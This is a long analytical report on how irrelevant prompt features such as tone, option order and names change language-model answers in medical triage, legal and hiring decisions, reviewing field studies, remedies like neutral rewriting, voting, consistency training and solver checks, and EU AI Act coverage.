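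Humans can also err in the same direction, and a bias that a whole profession shares does not cancel out any more than a model's does. Most of the judges in the war crimes experiment presumably leaned towards the same defendant, and the physicians' accuracy fell when patients wrote colourfully.

### Testing and correcting people

Models are much easier to test than people. Agarwal's team gave each model 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications, whereas the experiments on judges had between 31 and 299 participants. A judge will also remember the first version of a case when deciding the second, so researchers have to give the two versions to different judges.

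Court records are a poor substitute, because the cases of Black and White defendants may differ in ways that the records don't show. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012), in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, avoid this problem by comparing judges who were randomly assigned cases. This method can show that some judges treat minorities more harshly than other judges do, but it can't detect a bias that all judges share.

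Correcting people is difficult too. Training reduces judges' implicit bias for only a few hours or days, according to *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026). A correction to a model reaches every user at once and lasts until someone changes the model or the prompt. But corrections to models don't always work. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and its answers still treated sympathy as legally irrelevant.

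The ability to test a model is an advantage only if someone uses it. A hospital that installs a model without testing it on matched pairs gets the repeated errors and none of the benefit of testing.

### Which person, or nobody?

Professionals differ too much for "a doctor" or "a lawyer" to be a useful comparator. Lawfare describes a blinded study in which contract law professors rated answers to common legal questions. They judged 3.5% of the models' answers harmful, but nearly 40% of one professor's. Whether a client would gain or lose by switching to a model therefore depends on which professor the client has now. Similarly, a clinic should compare its system with the staff who would otherwise read the messages, working at their usual speed. If clinicians will review the system's advice, the clinic should test the two together, which the triage benchmark did not do.

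For many people the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. Suppose that 1,000 people who have no doctor to ask write to a chatbot at night, and 100 of them need emergency care. Without advice, 60 of the 100 would go to hospital. The chatbot persuades another 30 to go but talks 5 out of going, so 85 go. It has helped on balance, even if an anxious tone in the users' messages would have changed some of its answers. The flip rate doesn't measure the 30 or the 5. Estimating them requires knowing what people would have done on their own.

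The other 900 people matter too. The models in the benchmark recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. For someone without a doctor, an unnecessary visit may mean losing a day's pay or getting a large bill.

"Better than nothing" also applies only to people who would otherwise have had no help. If half the chatbot's users would otherwise have phoned a nurse, the chatbot should be compared with the nurse for that half. The balance of benefit and harm changes again if the health service closes the phone line because of the chatbot.

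The argument is harder to make in law, because a dispute has two sides. The American Arbitration Association, a private dispute-resolution body, has developed an AI platform intended to make decisions much cheaper. Someone with a claim worth less than a lawyer's fee might reasonably prefer an unsteady decision to none. But without the platform, the person on the other side might never have faced a claim, and they could now lose because of how someone worded the prompt.

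## Does sensitivity in tests predict failures in use?

A clinic that rejects a system because of its flip rate assumes that flips in a test predict bad advice in use. This assumption, the transfer premise, could be wrong for several reasons. The answers that flip might be no worse than the ones that stay the same. A system that flips often might do little harm because a nurse checks its advice. The failures that hurt people might have other causes, such as invented facts.

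### Are the answers that flip more often wrong?

Sensitivity is partly tied to error by definition, because when an irrelevant edit changes a decision, at least one of the two decisions is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the system changed its decision on 120 after an edit, and its original decision was wrong in 60 of those, or 50%. Among the 880 messages where the decision did not change, it was wrong in 40, or about 5%. A clinic that sent every message with a changed decision to a nurse would review 12% of the messages and catch 60 of the 100 original errors, but miss the other 40.

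Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured how well this kind of check works on 16 models and six general tests. They added an irrelevant sentence before each question. For example, they began an arithmetic question about visitors to Buckingham Palace by saying that many tourists had visited an ancient castle. They sampled 30 answers with the extra sentence and 30 without, and measured how far the answers shifted. They also tried two simpler checks, repeating the same prompt and rewording it.

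The table shows the probability that each check ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, averaged over the models. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Irrelevant sentence added | Same prompt repeated | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Facts in short answers | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
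| Common sense | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| High school statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The models' stated confidence scored only 0.49 to 0.54, so instability is a much better warning of errors. But its usefulness varies by subject, from very useful in arithmetic to almost useless in statistics. Repeating the question unchanged also did nearly as well as adding the irrelevant sentence, and slightly better than rewording on every test. Instability therefore seems to reflect mostly the model's general uncertainty about a question, not its reaction to a particular feature. The evidence on rewording is mixed, however, because *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers across paraphrases brought models' confidence closer to their real accuracy.

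Results in medicine vary by model. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models each of 94 quiz cases 20 times with the same prompt. Agreement among the 20 answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well for Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) and GPT-5 (0.74), and less well for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.67). For the older GPT-4o, the score was 0.58, not clearly better than guessing.

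In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4 on 518 licensing-exam cases, 100 times under each of five prompts, and found no correlation between consistency and diagnostic accuracy. Their method may have hidden a correlation. They compared the meaning of whole answers, so two long explanations could count as similar even if they named different diseases. They also took the accuracy figures from an earlier study's answers instead of the answers whose consistency they measured.

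### Errors that never flip

A model trained before a statute changed may state the old rule no matter how a lawyer phrases the question. Comparing its answers across phrasings would not reveal the mistake, because they would all state the same rule.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied stable errors in four open models from 2024, the largest with 14 billion parameters. An error counted as stable if the model gave the same wrong answer 16 times, once with randomness off and 15 times with it on. The paper tested semantic entropy, a common check that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. On trivia and science questions, the check scored 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between runs, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were stable. It could hardly have done better on stable errors, because they vary as little as confident correct answers do. Some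 scores fell below 0.5 because a few correct answers varied, so the check rated them as more likely to be wrong than the stable errors.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, flips will reveal a shrinking share of errors. Results for reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 fit this pattern. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, more than 1,000 questions from the US law school admission test. The leading models scored 97 to 99% however the prompt was worded, and shuffling the options made no meaningful difference. Taking the majority of five answers didn't improve scores, so the few remaining errors were probably mostly stable. However, the test requires no knowledge of law, and each question has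 a single right answer.

Steady answers to hard questions can often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who put each question to a GPT-4.1 model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those steady answers were wrong. Its error rate over all the cases was 52%, so trusting only the steady answers would have reduced errors very little.

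Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of this apparent confidence came from the options' positions. This supports testing with edited prompts as well as repeated ones, because repeating a prompt will not reveal an irrelevant feature that misleads the model in every run.

Rewording questions also misses many errors. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, gave five small models medical exam questions, each worded five ways. Google's Gemma 2 2B gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings for 77 of 200 licensing-exam questions, well over half of its errors on that exam. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports that semantic entropy scored just 0.58 on questions that people often get wrong, because models tend to repeat the common misconception with confidence. Patients' questions often involve such misconceptions.

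A second model can catch some stable errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. But Ding found that GPT and smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so agreement between two models is only modestly reassuring.

### Are steadier systems more accurate?

Sensitivity in tests does not always predict failures in use, at least among weaker models. Gemma 2 was the most consistent of the five models Hariprasad tested, but it scored only 33 to 43.5% on the three exams. Llama 3.2 3B was less consistent but scored 49 to 65%. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, a study of models that read heart tracings, also found that the most accurate model was the least consistent and that the most consistent model was the least accurate.

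This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that more accurate models have lower flip rates, but the models' accuracy may explain the difference. A highly accurate model has to be steady, while a model that is right 40% of the time can be steady or erratic. Steadiness is therefore most informative for models of middling accuracy, since it reveals little about a poor model and adds little to what accuracy already shows about a very good one.

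Systems with similar consistency can still differ in accuracy. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares a system that works through written triage guidelines with a version that only reads the same guideline. Over ten runs of each of 50 scenarios, their consistency scores were almost identical (0.974 and 0.970). But the full system was right on every run in 47 scenarios, compared with 43 for the simpler one, which was wrong on all ten runs of one scenario. A third version, which searched the web instead, changed its answer in 13 of the 50 scenarios.

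### What happened when people used the models

The sensitivity tests involved no patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Participants read scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which newer models have since replaced. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

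When the models received the full scenario directly, without a user, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants in every group that used a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care and was significantly better at naming conditions.

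The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points were lost before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost afterwards, when participants left the condition out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct, so participants had to pick out the right one. More than half of the loss therefore came at a stage that even a model completely insensitive to irrelevant prompt features might not have improved.

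Sensitivity to wording could explain some of the first 26 points, but missing information probably explains more. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

Two participants in the study described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, yet the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A high flip rate in tests would lead one to expect this kind of failure, which could kill someone. But the messages were not a matched pair, and random variation could have produced the difference even if they had been identical. The study doesn't estimate how common such reversals were.

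The usual tests also did not predict how well people would do. The models' scores on 236 exam questions about the same conditions had little correlation with participants' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

The team then replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, more often than real people did, and their results were far more uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. When they scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing the level of care, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real people.

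A flip test also runs without real users, so it might predict users' results just as badly. Bean and colleagues did not measure flip rates, and they tested only three models, too few to show whether flip rates predict those results. They argue that erratic replies make it hard for people to learn how a model behaves, and that even occasional errors could lead people to disregard its advice. If so, sensitivity could do harm that a count of wrong answers would not measure.

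### Clinical assistants in the field

Clinicians can filter out bad suggestions before they reach a patient, and the field results are better where they do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with an AI tool that alerted them to possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

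*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, measured patient outcomes in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers found no sign of harm. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that took histories from patients with urgent concerns and suggested diagnoses to them. Its management plans were rated similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's own doctors.

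The main results of these studies are about errors, outcomes and quality, not flip rates measured before launch, so they can't show whether a less sensitive system would have done better. A sensitive assistant could do well in a trial if clinicians discarded its odd suggestions, but the same model could still be dangerous for a patient using it without a clinician.

There is little broader evidence. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a 2026 review, cites a search of 4,609 records on clinical language models that found 19 randomised trials and almost no data on patient outcomes. It also describes a study by Hager and colleagues, who tested models on 2,400 real hospital cases and found that the order and quantity of information affected the results. Sensitivity therefore occurs with real cases as well as artificial edits, but the study used records, and no patient received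 the models' advice.

### Tracing a real failure to its cause

The best-known legal failures of chatbots happened because models made up sources and lawyers did not check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the other side noticed because it could not find them. Rewording the request might have produced different fake cases or none, but sensitivity to wording was not the basic fault. Models can also fail because they lack knowledge, as when a model has never seen a new drug warning.

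Flips are much harder to notice than invented citations. A patient sends one message and receives one plausible answer. To see a flip, the patient would have to send the message again with a different tone or spelling, and people who have just received clear advice have little reason to do that. The two participants with haemorrhage symptoms each saw a single reply, and researchers found the contradiction only when they read both conversations. A rejected borrower likewise sees only one denial letter. Public incident reports will therefore tend to contain far more invented citations than flips, even if flips do more harm.

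Whoever runs the system can test whether a suspected feature of the prompt caused a wrong answer, provided they kept the exact prompt and model version. They can remove the feature and send both versions of the prompt many times. The table shows three possible results.

| Wrong with the feature | Wrong without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 runs | 10 of 100 runs | the irrelevant feature |
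| 50 of 100 runs | 50 of 100 runs | random variation |
| 100 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs | a stable error, such as missing knowledge |

Several cases in which models made mistakes would be worth rerunning without the irrelevant material. In one of Bean's conversations, a model fixed on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. At Erste Bank, the model missed an exception in a loan file that contained conditions left over from an older loan. Both mistakes look like reactions to irrelevant material, but only a rerun could confirm that.

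An operator can also search its logs for nearly identical messages that received different advice. This would find some flips that nobody reported, but would miss those caused by features that make the messages look different, such as a change of dialect.

### A study that could settle the question

Bean's experiment had real users but no flip rates, while the triage benchmark measured sensitivity but had no outcomes. A conclusive study would need both, for the same systems. It could work like this:

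1. Choose at least ten systems, and measure each one's accuracy, repeat noise and excess flip rate before launch.
2. Publish those figures, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.
3. Assign clinics to the systems at random.
4. Have clinicians audit a random sample of cases without knowing which system gave the advice.
5. Test whether the flip rates predict the audited failures.

Comparing flip rates and failure rates across three systems would not be enough to show that the two are related, since they would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. Even with ten systems, the correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

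The audit has to include cases that nobody complained about. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a triage tool that assessed 6,193 surgical cases. Physicians gave feedback on only 17% of them, and the tool's reported sensitivity comes from that subset. It identified 94% of the patients there who needed the service. The physicians could also see the tool's recommendation before they gave their own view. If they were less likely to comment on cases that looked routine, the figure could leave out patients whom the tool had wrongly passed over.

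The analysis also has to separate sensitivity from plain inaccuracy, because inaccurate systems often flip more. One way is to fit the equation:

failure rate in use = a + b × error rate in tests + c × excess flip rate

The flip rate adds nothing to an ordinary accuracy test if c is close to zero. If c is clearly positive, then of two systems with the same accuracy, the one with the lower flip rate is safer.

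The main obstacle is the number of patients a study would need. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in the Kenyan trial. A study would need about 14,000 patients per system to distinguish a failure rate of 2.0% from one of 2.5%, and more if patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. Wrong triage decisions are more common than failed treatments, so studying them would require fewer patients, about 3,800 per system to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 12%.

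A single hospital could test, at much lower cost, whether flips in advice identify dangerous cases within one system. It could take several thousand logged messages with audited outcomes, change an irrelevant feature in each, and check whether the patients whose advice flips were also those who had come to harm. The results would not show whether hospitals should prefer systems whose advice flips less often.

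The same design is harder to apply outside medicine. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so auditors would have to review the refusals, or the lender would have to approve a few of those applicants at random. In a close legal case, auditors may disagree about which answer was right. Medicine is therefore the most practical place to start, though a result there would not necessarily hold for loans or lawsuits.

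## Can the sensitivity be reduced enough?

If irrelevant details change a system's answers too often, a clinic can keep using it but change what the model reads, how the model's answers are combined, which model it uses, or who makes the final decision. How much this helps depends on the feature. Averaging answers across different orderings can remove the effect of option order almost completely, but the evidence is much weaker for tone and for signs of a person's background.

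A remedy can also lower the flip rate without making the system safer. It may hide a material fact, so that two different cases look alike. It may make a wrong answer consistent, or reduce sensitivity only to the features that someone thought to test.

### Intake forms and neutral rewriting

A fixed form replaces the patient's message with fields such as age, symptoms and when they began. A patient who ticks "vomiting" and "since yesterday" cannot apologise, type in capitals or sound unsure. The form can also include fields for details that people forget to mention, as many of Bean's participants did.

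A form can leave out a relevant fact because it has no field for it. When Li and colleagues removed the symptom history from 949 exam questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 38.0%, whereas adding an anxious sentence had lowered it by only 1.2 points. A form that leaves out an important question could therefore lower accuracy far more than the tone it removes.

With neutral rewriting, patients write freely and a model edits their messages. Li and colleagues tried this on their 2,697 real patient questions. A model rewrote each message as a short third-person case description, without emotion or irrelevant details, ending with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" Another model then checked the description against a list of facts taken from the original message.

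Five models from 2025 answered both versions five times each. To score the answers, the researchers had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 draw up lists of the plausible, most likely and dangerous conditions for each patient. A condition went on a list if at least two of the three models chose it. The table shows the results before and after rewriting, with the replies doctors gave to the original messages.

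| Model | Listed diagnoses that were plausible | Likely conditions covered | Dangerous conditions covered | Diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% | 4.5 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% | 7.5 → 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% | 4.6 → 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% | 4.6 → 3.5 |
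| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% | 4.7 → 3.6 |
| Doctors (original only) | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% | 2.2 |

Rewriting made every model's list shorter and slightly more plausible, but the lists omitted more of the important conditions. The answers also sounded more certain. The share of Claude Haiku's answers that expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis fell from 68% to 23%.

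Some of this may be due to the question rather than the neutral language. The rewritten version always asked for the single most likely diagnosis, and a shorter list is a sensible response to that. But rewriting only the tone also shifted the results, so the new question is probably not the whole explanation. A clinic could test this by ending the rewritten message with "Which conditions should a doctor rule out?"

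Li and colleagues don't consider either version better overall, and they point out that rewriting made the models' replies more like doctors' replies. But a doctor who names two conditions can ask a follow-up question or examine the patient. The rewritten version did worse on the measure that matters most to a clinic mainly worried about missed emergencies. Two clinicians who checked 50 cases agreed that the reference list of dangerous conditions was incomplete in 10 of them.

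The experiment also doesn't show whether rewriting reduces flips, because it did not compare two versions of the same message after rewriting both. And the rewritten messages still included the patient's own guess, phrased as "the patient wonders if". In the exam questions, a sentence rejecting the model's usual answer changed whether the answer was correct in 31.6% of cases, more than twice as often as the anxious sentence did.

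### Removing names

Employers often delete names from job applications, but the rest of a résumé can still reveal a person's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés and made 40 versions of each. Each version added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one sex.

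The models could identify a candidate's ethnic group almost perfectly from languages alone, and could infer the candidate's sex from activities and hobbies. When they chose between each version and the same résumé without these additions, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Versions associated with Chinese men usually did best. Asking the models to explain their choice helped some of them but widened the average gap to 7.2 points. Like the fairness instructions in the mortgage experiments, asking for explanations is not a dependable remedy.

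An employer could delete the languages as well, at least for jobs that don't need them. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether models could still infer an applicant's background from other details. They gave all 620 of their résumés for Australian jobs the same language line and varied only the community activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time. With the subtlest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

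However, the candidates' backgrounds changed their scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so a model can recognise a candidate's background without changing the score much. When the researchers forced the models to choose between two candidates, minority candidates seemed to be at a severe disadvantage, but the disadvantage disappeared once the models could declare a tie. Forced choice can't explain the Singapore result, because the models in that study could also declare a tie. The two studies used different models and different ethnic groups, so an employer would have to test its own system.

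Karvonen and Marks changed the model instead of the résumé, removing the patterns in its internal activity that correspond to race. Although they derived these patterns from separate, artificial data, removing them significantly reduced the bias linked to college affiliations in résumés without names. This is encouraging because the method worked on a cue it was not designed for, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of most leading models don't give.

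Deleting personal details can also remove a relevant fact, such as a patient's sex when the complaint is pelvic pain or an applicant's languages when the job is interpreting.

### Averaging over option orders

Suppose a clinic's model would give "come in" a probability of 55% on the merits, but being listed first adds 10 points to either option. "Come in" then gets 65% when it is first and 45% when it is second, so the decision flips. The average of the two orders is 55%. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the general method, which is to run every possible order, average each option's score and choose the highest. The original order can't affect the result because every average includes the same set of orders.

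Running a question with its options in every possible order takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. A clinic can use a few orders instead, but a small bias remains. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a method called PriDe that takes less computation. It estimates a model's preference for each letter from 5% of the questions and then corrects for it.

Removing the bias does not necessarily make the answers better. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reordered the scores that model judges could choose from. Averaging over ten balanced orders clearly improved agreement with human raters in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias, and clearly worsened it in none.

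*PageRecall* (2026) shows how small the practical gain can be. A system that answers questions about research papers had chosen D, the last option, for 22 of 50 questions. Its developers then asked each question with the options in three different orders and took the majority answer. Accuracy on their development questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, a gain of just two correct answers.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote can improve accuracy even if the order stays the same. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) therefore compares a vote over eight presentations in different orders with a vote over eight repeats of the original. A clinic should make the same comparison before attributing any improvement to reordering.

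Averaging over option orders keeps every fact in the prompt and works on any question with listed options, but it can't be used on free-text answers. It doesn't reduce sensitivity to tone or spelling. If the model rates the wrong diagnosis highest based on the content of the case, averaging will produce that diagnosis every time.

### Voting across rewordings

A clinic can also send a model several rewordings of a message and use the most common answer. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording a question often changes a model's answer from right to wrong, and often from wrong to right. Using the most common answer could therefore correct some errors and introduce others.

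Taking the majority answer across five wordings favours the answer the model gives most often, so it helps with cases the model mostly gets right and hurts with the others. If errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time on a case the model gets right under 70% of wordings, but only 16% of the time on a case it gets right under 30%.

Voting across different models has a similar limit. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) collected 13,886 exam questions on which at least two of four strong models chose the same wrong option. On these questions, a method that also used the relationships between the models' answers beat majority voting by more than 7 points, so combining answers differently can correct some of the errors that majority voting leaves.

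The rewordings also have to vary the feature that affects the model's answer. Five paraphrases of an anxious message may all sound anxious, and then the vote won't remove the effect of anxiety. If the paraphrases leave the anxiety out, the clinic is doing neutral rewriting again, with the same risks. Either way, someone or something has to write the five rewordings, and the model has to produce five times as many answers.

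### Training models to answer alike

Training takes a lot of computation up front but adds little or no computation to each answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes consistency training as encouraging a model to respond consistently to clean and altered versions of a prompt, without directly teaching it a new behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should make consistency a training goal, extends the idea to users' race, sex and social class where these should not affect the answer.

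Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained two small models from 2024 to agree with their own majority answers. They put each question into 4 to 15 templates and found the answer that a model gave under more than half of them. Training made that answer more likely under every template and pulled the model's less confident responses towards its most confident ones. The method needs no answer key and skips questions without a majority answer.

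Across 11 language tests, the chance that Qwen2.5-3B gave different answers under two templates fell from 33% to 22%. Its average performance score (F1, out of 100) rose by 8.9 points. The gains mostly carried over to tests and templates not used in training.

On a few tests, however, the model became more consistent without getting better at the task. In one, it had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Agreement between templates rose from 85% to 87%, while the F1 score fell from 11 to 10. The majority answer was often wrong on this test, and training reinforced it. The templates varied only the wording of the task, so the results don't show whether the method would make a model less sensitive to a patient's tone or spelling.

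Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried to make a model give men and women equally informative advice about jobs and investments. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from 2024. Group relative policy optimisation is a form of training by reward, and each round worked as follows:

1. The model received a male and a female version of a question and wrote three answers to each.
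2. Each answer earned a reward, R = α × information + β × consistency, where α and β add up to 1.
3. The program compared each reward with the group's average: advantage = (R − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
4. Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

"Information" here means Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each symbol's share of the text. A text has higher entropy when it uses a wider variety of symbols more evenly. The consistency score is higher when the answers to the male and female versions have similar entropy.

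| Advice | Entropy before training (men / women) | Entropy after training (men / women) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.56 / 4.62 | 4.56 / 4.56 |
| Investments | 4.35 / 4.56 | 4.45 / 4.48 |

The two gaps shrank after training, but neither was statistically significant before it (p = 0.07 and 0.16). Of the 51 questions, 3 showed a significant gap before training and 2 did afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three.

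A more basic problem is that entropy doesn't measure meaning. "Sell the bonds and keep the shares" and "Sell the shares and keep the bonds" contain the same symbols, so they have the same entropy. A model that gave the first answer to men and the second to women would get a perfect consistency score. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can even out the entropy of the answers, but not that men and women received the same advice.

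### Checking the law with a solver

The logic-solver version of GPT-5.2 mentioned earlier is called LexGuard. Chen and colleagues designed it so that the language model proposes facts and statutes, while a separate program decides whether the law applies. It works in four steps:

1. A model translates each statute into formal conditions. For example, a rule might state that if someone intentionally causes minor harm, the sentence is at most 36 months.
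2. One copy of the model acts as prosecutor and another as defence counsel. Each extracts facts from the case, linked to the passages that support them, and suggests statutes.
3. The solver checks whether the facts meet every condition of each suggested statute and rejects the statutes that fail.
4. If the two sides' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict, and the agents go back to the text.

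No condition includes the defendant's wealth or ethnicity, so the solver can't use either. The table compares LexGuard with GPT-5.2 on its own.

| Test | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Should-change edits: change-alignment score (out of 1) | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Should-not-change edits: same statutes as before | 6% | 26% |
| Similar statutes: all the right ones chosen | 59% | 89% |

LexGuard improved on both kinds of edit, so it did not gain stability by ignoring material changes. The solver seems to be essential. Without it, the F1 score for naming specific offences fell from 79 to 61, below the 70 that GPT-5.2 achieved alone. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step was no substitute, because it then kept the same statutes in only 4% of the cases where they should not have changed.

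Even with the solver, the statutes changed in 74% of those cases. The edits were deliberate attacks. The agents still had to read them, and a solver can't correct a false fact or recover one that the agents missed. In the published breakdown by type of attack, LexGuard named exactly the right statutes in only 5 to 11% of cases before the attack, which means many of the answers that stayed the same were at least partly wrong.

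Each case took about ten calls to the model, 107 seconds and 8 US cents. That is cheap for a court, but a chatbot user would find it slow. More importantly, the method covers only statutes with definite conditions. It could help decide which theft provision applies, but not whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

### Sending flips to a person

A clinic can keep the system as it is and send a nurse every message on which the advice flips. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the nurse would review 120. If the nurse decides 85% of these correctly, 18 will be wrong. Adding the 40 errors on messages where the advice never flipped gives a total of 58, down from 100. If the nurse is right only half the time, the total stays at 100.

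The result therefore depends on how well people do on these cases, which no published experiment seems to have measured. The cases may be harder than average, since models tend to change their answers when the decision is close. The nurse also reads the same anxious or colourful message that affected the model's answer. It would be sensible for the nurse to decide before seeing the system's advice, so that a plausible explanation doesn't sway the decision.

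Testing more versions of each message catches more flips but creates more work. The study of Jev-style models proposes reporting both the share of questions on which all eight presentations lead to the same answer and the accuracy of those answers. A clinic could use these figures to choose how many messages to leave to the system. But it would still miss wrong answers that stay the same in every version, and flips caused by features it didn't vary.

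### What has to be tested again

Each of these remedies changes the product, so the clinic can't rely on the flip rates it measured before. How much it has to retest depends on what changed.

| Remedy | What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Intake form, rewriting or removing names | the text the model reads | accuracy, flips and whether material facts survive |
| Averaging or voting | the rule for combining answers | accuracy, flips, repeat noise and response time |
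| Consistency training or editing the model's internals | the model | everything, including refusals |
| Solver | how the system reaches its decision | everything, and the rules again whenever the law changes |
| Human review of flips | who decides the flagged cases | the staff and the system together |

Human review requires the least retesting, because the model's advice on unflagged messages stays the same. The other remedies also require a new round of tests with edits that should change the advice.

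The clinic should also leave some irrelevant features out of the tests it uses to choose a remedy, then test the chosen remedy on them. For example, if it picks the method that works best on typing errors and anxious wording, it should then test that method on dialect or a relative's opinion.

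## What do the rules require, and where could a threshold be set?

None of the main EU, US or UK rules on medicine, courts, lending or hiring sets a maximum flip rate. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to set their own limits in advance and test against them, but this part of the Act does not apply yet.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU even if they are based elsewhere (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include judging a person's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, triaging emergency patients and helping a court interpret the facts or the law. Annex I covers products, such as many medical devices, that already need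 an outside safety assessment.

Some of the systems in the experiments would fall outside these lists. Erste Bank's tool checks loans to companies, whereas Annex III mentions only the creditworthiness of individuals. A law firm's research assistant is not listed either, though the same software would be covered if a court used it. A general chatbot that a patient consults at home is harder to classify, because the classification depends on the purpose its maker intended.

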